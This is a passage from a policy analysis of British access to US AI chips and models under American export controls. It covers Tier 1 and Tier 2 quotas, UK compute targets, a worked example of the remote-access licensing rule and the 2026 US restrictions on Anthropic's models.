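The action plan called for far more chips than the British government had. Clifford recommended government-owned capacity equivalent to 100,000 GPUs by 2030, according to a press report that Today in the Markets republished. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, had about 5,000. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response*, ministers agreed to expand public capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

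Britain does not manufacture chips of this kind, so meeting the target depended on continuing to import them. Britain could reasonably expect to do so under the 2023 controls. That expectation would have remained reasonable with Tier 1 status, but a Tier 2 listing would have put it in doubt.

The table compares British plans with the framework's limit of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for ordinary licenses in each Tier 2 country. It counts each GPU in the government's figures as one H100. The last row is a hypothetical private project using Nvidia's B200, a newer Blackwell chip. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 36,000.

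| Project | Total TPP | In H100s | Share of one Tier 2 country's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 79 million | 5,000 | 10% |
| Public capacity target for 2030 | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 200% |
| Private project with 120,000 B200s | 4,320 million | 273,000 | 547% |

These percentages overstate what the UK would have lost in Tier 2. The limit ran only to the end of 2027, three years before the British target date. A government agreement with the United States could also have doubled the limit to 100,000 H100s, the size of the public target.

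The 50,000 limit did not apply to validated end users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. A single company with national validated end user status could have installed 5,064 million TPP in Britain by 2027, enough for the whole private project in the table. An American cloud company with universal status and one million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Britain under the 7% limit.

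The largest builders could therefore probably still have built in a Tier 2 Britain, though they would have had to meet US security standards and stay within quarterly allowances. Universities and smaller companies would have had a harder time, because they would have needed licenses for anything above the small-order exception and their orders would have counted against the same national allocation.

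In February 2025, Hmaidi and Chang similarly judged in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that the national quotas were high enough to make little difference to the EU in the short run, but that the framework could influence where companies built. A cloud provider with customers in Austria, which was in Tier 2, might put its data center in Germany, which was in Tier 1. Britain could have attracted business in the same way if BIS had enforced the limits on Tier 2.

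### Power, sites and money

The UK's AI computing capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to an infographic for the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaFLOP here means a billion billion operations per second. The 2025 figure is 5% of the 2030 target of 420.

US quantity limits cannot explain the remaining 95%, because none ever applied to ordinary British buyers. The more obvious constraints are domestic. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 200,000 British homes. Cooling and other equipment would need more power, and the operator would also need a site with planning permission and a large enough grid connection.

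Ministers have concentrated on these problems. The one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes five AI Growth Zones, where the government wants to speed up data center construction, and a £2 billion budget for the twentyfold expansion. If the expansion used 100,000 H100s, the budget would be £20,000 per chip, including buildings and networking. Newer chips should provide more computing power for the money, but the budget is still tight.

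Private investors have pledged much more, £68 billion since January 2025 by the government's count, though some of these pledges may not result in working data centers.

### Cooperation after May 2025

One day after the date of Commerce's first press release on the repeal, a member of the House of Lords asked what a planned technology partnership with the United States would mean for British AI regulation. The government replied on May 28, 2025, that it had held "early discussions" with the US about working more closely on advanced technology (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

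In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. The United States suspended work on it that December, during a trade disagreement. The memorandum did not amend the EAR, so British access to chips depended on BIS's regulations before and after the suspension.

The UK continued to cooperate on export controls outside the framework. In October 2026 the ECJU gave exporters advance notice of new British controls in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). The changes cover chipmaking equipment, advanced computing technologies and specialized materials, among other things. The ECJU attributed them to decisions that international export control groups made in 2025 and to the UK's "wider international commitments". It did not mention the framework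 or a US request.

Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on November 3, 2026, as statutory instrument 2026/1150. They were due to come into force on December 1, subject to parliamentary procedure, according to Mr. Sanctions' updated *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The regulations also revoke General Export Authorisation No 001, a standing permission for some dual-use exports, because a newer British license has replaced it. Exporters already registered to use the old authorization have until April 1, 2027, to switch. The revocation does not apply in Northern Ireland, where the EU's version of the authorization remains in effect.

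The European Commission had made a similar update in September. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, machines for cleaning silicon wafers, and some advanced computing chips. Both updates draw on the 2025 reviews by the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, two export control groups that also include the US.

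This form of cooperation concerns which exports each country controls and does not give Britain a right to buy American chips. A British company that wants to sell used chips abroad has to check the UK's control list as well as the EAR.

### A British data center under the remote-access rule

Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, US controls can apply to a British business that needed no license to buy its chips. Suppose a British company has a data center near Manchester with 5,000 H100s, and one of its customers is the London subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen.

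The customer rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP. This is below the 12 million TPP threshold (about 760 H100s), so the operator needs no license. The customer then asks for 800, or 12.6 million TPP, and the operator needs a US license, even though the chips are already in Britain and neither company is American. If the data center used B200s, it would cross the threshold at 334 chips.

Several changes to the example would not help the operator:

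- It moves 400 of the chips to a linked data center in Leeds. BIS adds the two sites together.
- It rents the chips to a British reseller, knowing that the reseller will supply the Chinese-owned customer. The rule covers indirect access too.
- It bought the chips secondhand. Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies whether or not the present holder took part in the original sale.
- A British manufacturer built the servers. The EAR sometimes exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts, but that exemption is not available here.

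The use does matter: the operator needs no license if the customer runs only a commercial recommender system.

It is less clear whether the chips count together toward the license threshold if two unrelated Chinese-owned customers rent 400 H100s each. In its summary, BIS refers to data centers that supply "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but elsewhere it refers to computing power for "an entity". Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate. A cautious operator would add the two customers' chips together and apply for a license.

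The operator also has to know who owns its customers. If a Chinese group buys a British startup that rents 1,000 H100s, the operator will need a license to keep serving it. BIS expects operators to check both direct and indirect ownership, and it may add foreign companies to the Entity List if they help others evade the rule. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

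### The restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered the American company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the government was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards.

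British users lost access to both models under an order aimed at foreigners. In the House of Lords on June 16, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister told peers that both models were then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, with checks on users' nationality. When SC Media UK published its report, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organizations. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

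The UK was still legally in Tier 1 when this happened, but the listing did not help. License Exception AIA would have let qualifying British companies receive controlled model weights. However, most customers of commercial models never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse those requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to both models before their release. The minister presented this as evidence of Britain's standing in AI security. Early access allowed the government to warn British companies about the risks in advance, but it did not keep the models available to them. When asked whether the US would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the problem, the minister said the government was in touch with Washington but would not comment on US export control decisions.

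Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, told SC Media UK that chip controls generally set out restrictions in advance, whereas this order came with little notice. Her description of chip controls fits the framework, which gave companies four months to prepare, better than it fits the remote-access rule, most of which applied from the day of publication.

### Whether allied status leaves Britain dependent on US decisions

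Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, had argued in a March 2026 debate that Britain was exposed to this kind of decision. She said the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict access to advanced chips, and could immediately cut British companies off from cloud services, software and AI tools by adding them to the Entity List (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026).

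She was right about the chips, since BIS could use the rule to block their sale to a listed British company. Her point about cloud services went further than BIS's position at the time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had generally held that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server was not an export if the customer could not download it. But three months later, the order to Anthropic cut off this kind of use.

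Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that the government could not rely on allies and should do more to build a full set of British technologies. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national AI institute), told the Lords that the US would restrict access again. He proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

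The government replies that Britain does not need to make everything itself. The technology secretary has defined sovereign capability as having what the UK needs to become a global leader in AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty*. That definition leaves room for imported chips. In the June debate, the minister said sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", so that other countries would need British technology too. She pointed to £500 million for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

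This kind of leverage would take years to build, and the government has not shown that it could change a US decision made at short notice. In the foreword to the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published earlier that June, the technology secretary acknowledged that chip supply was becoming more concentrated and geopolitical competition more intense.

A stronger reply is that allied status did not create Britain's dependence on US chips. Hmaidi and Chang argued in 2025 that countries would have to follow US rules until China or another supplier offered the most advanced chips, and that applies to both Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries. Being an ally has meant fewer restrictions for Britain, where a university can buy 5,000 H100s today without a license, while a Malaysian university needs one. But the US can withdraw this treatment without British consent, since the Commerce Secretary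 can add countries to the group that needs licenses.

The risk also differs between chips and models. If the US stopped selling chips to Britain, those already in British data centers would keep working, though operators might struggle to get repairs and replacements. A company that relies on a model running on Anthropic's computers would lose the model as soon as its access was cut off. More British data centers would therefore protect users from a sudden cut-off only if those users also had a capable model to run there. The minister promised to discuss Lord Tarassenko's proposal with the technology department and to share the reply with the House.
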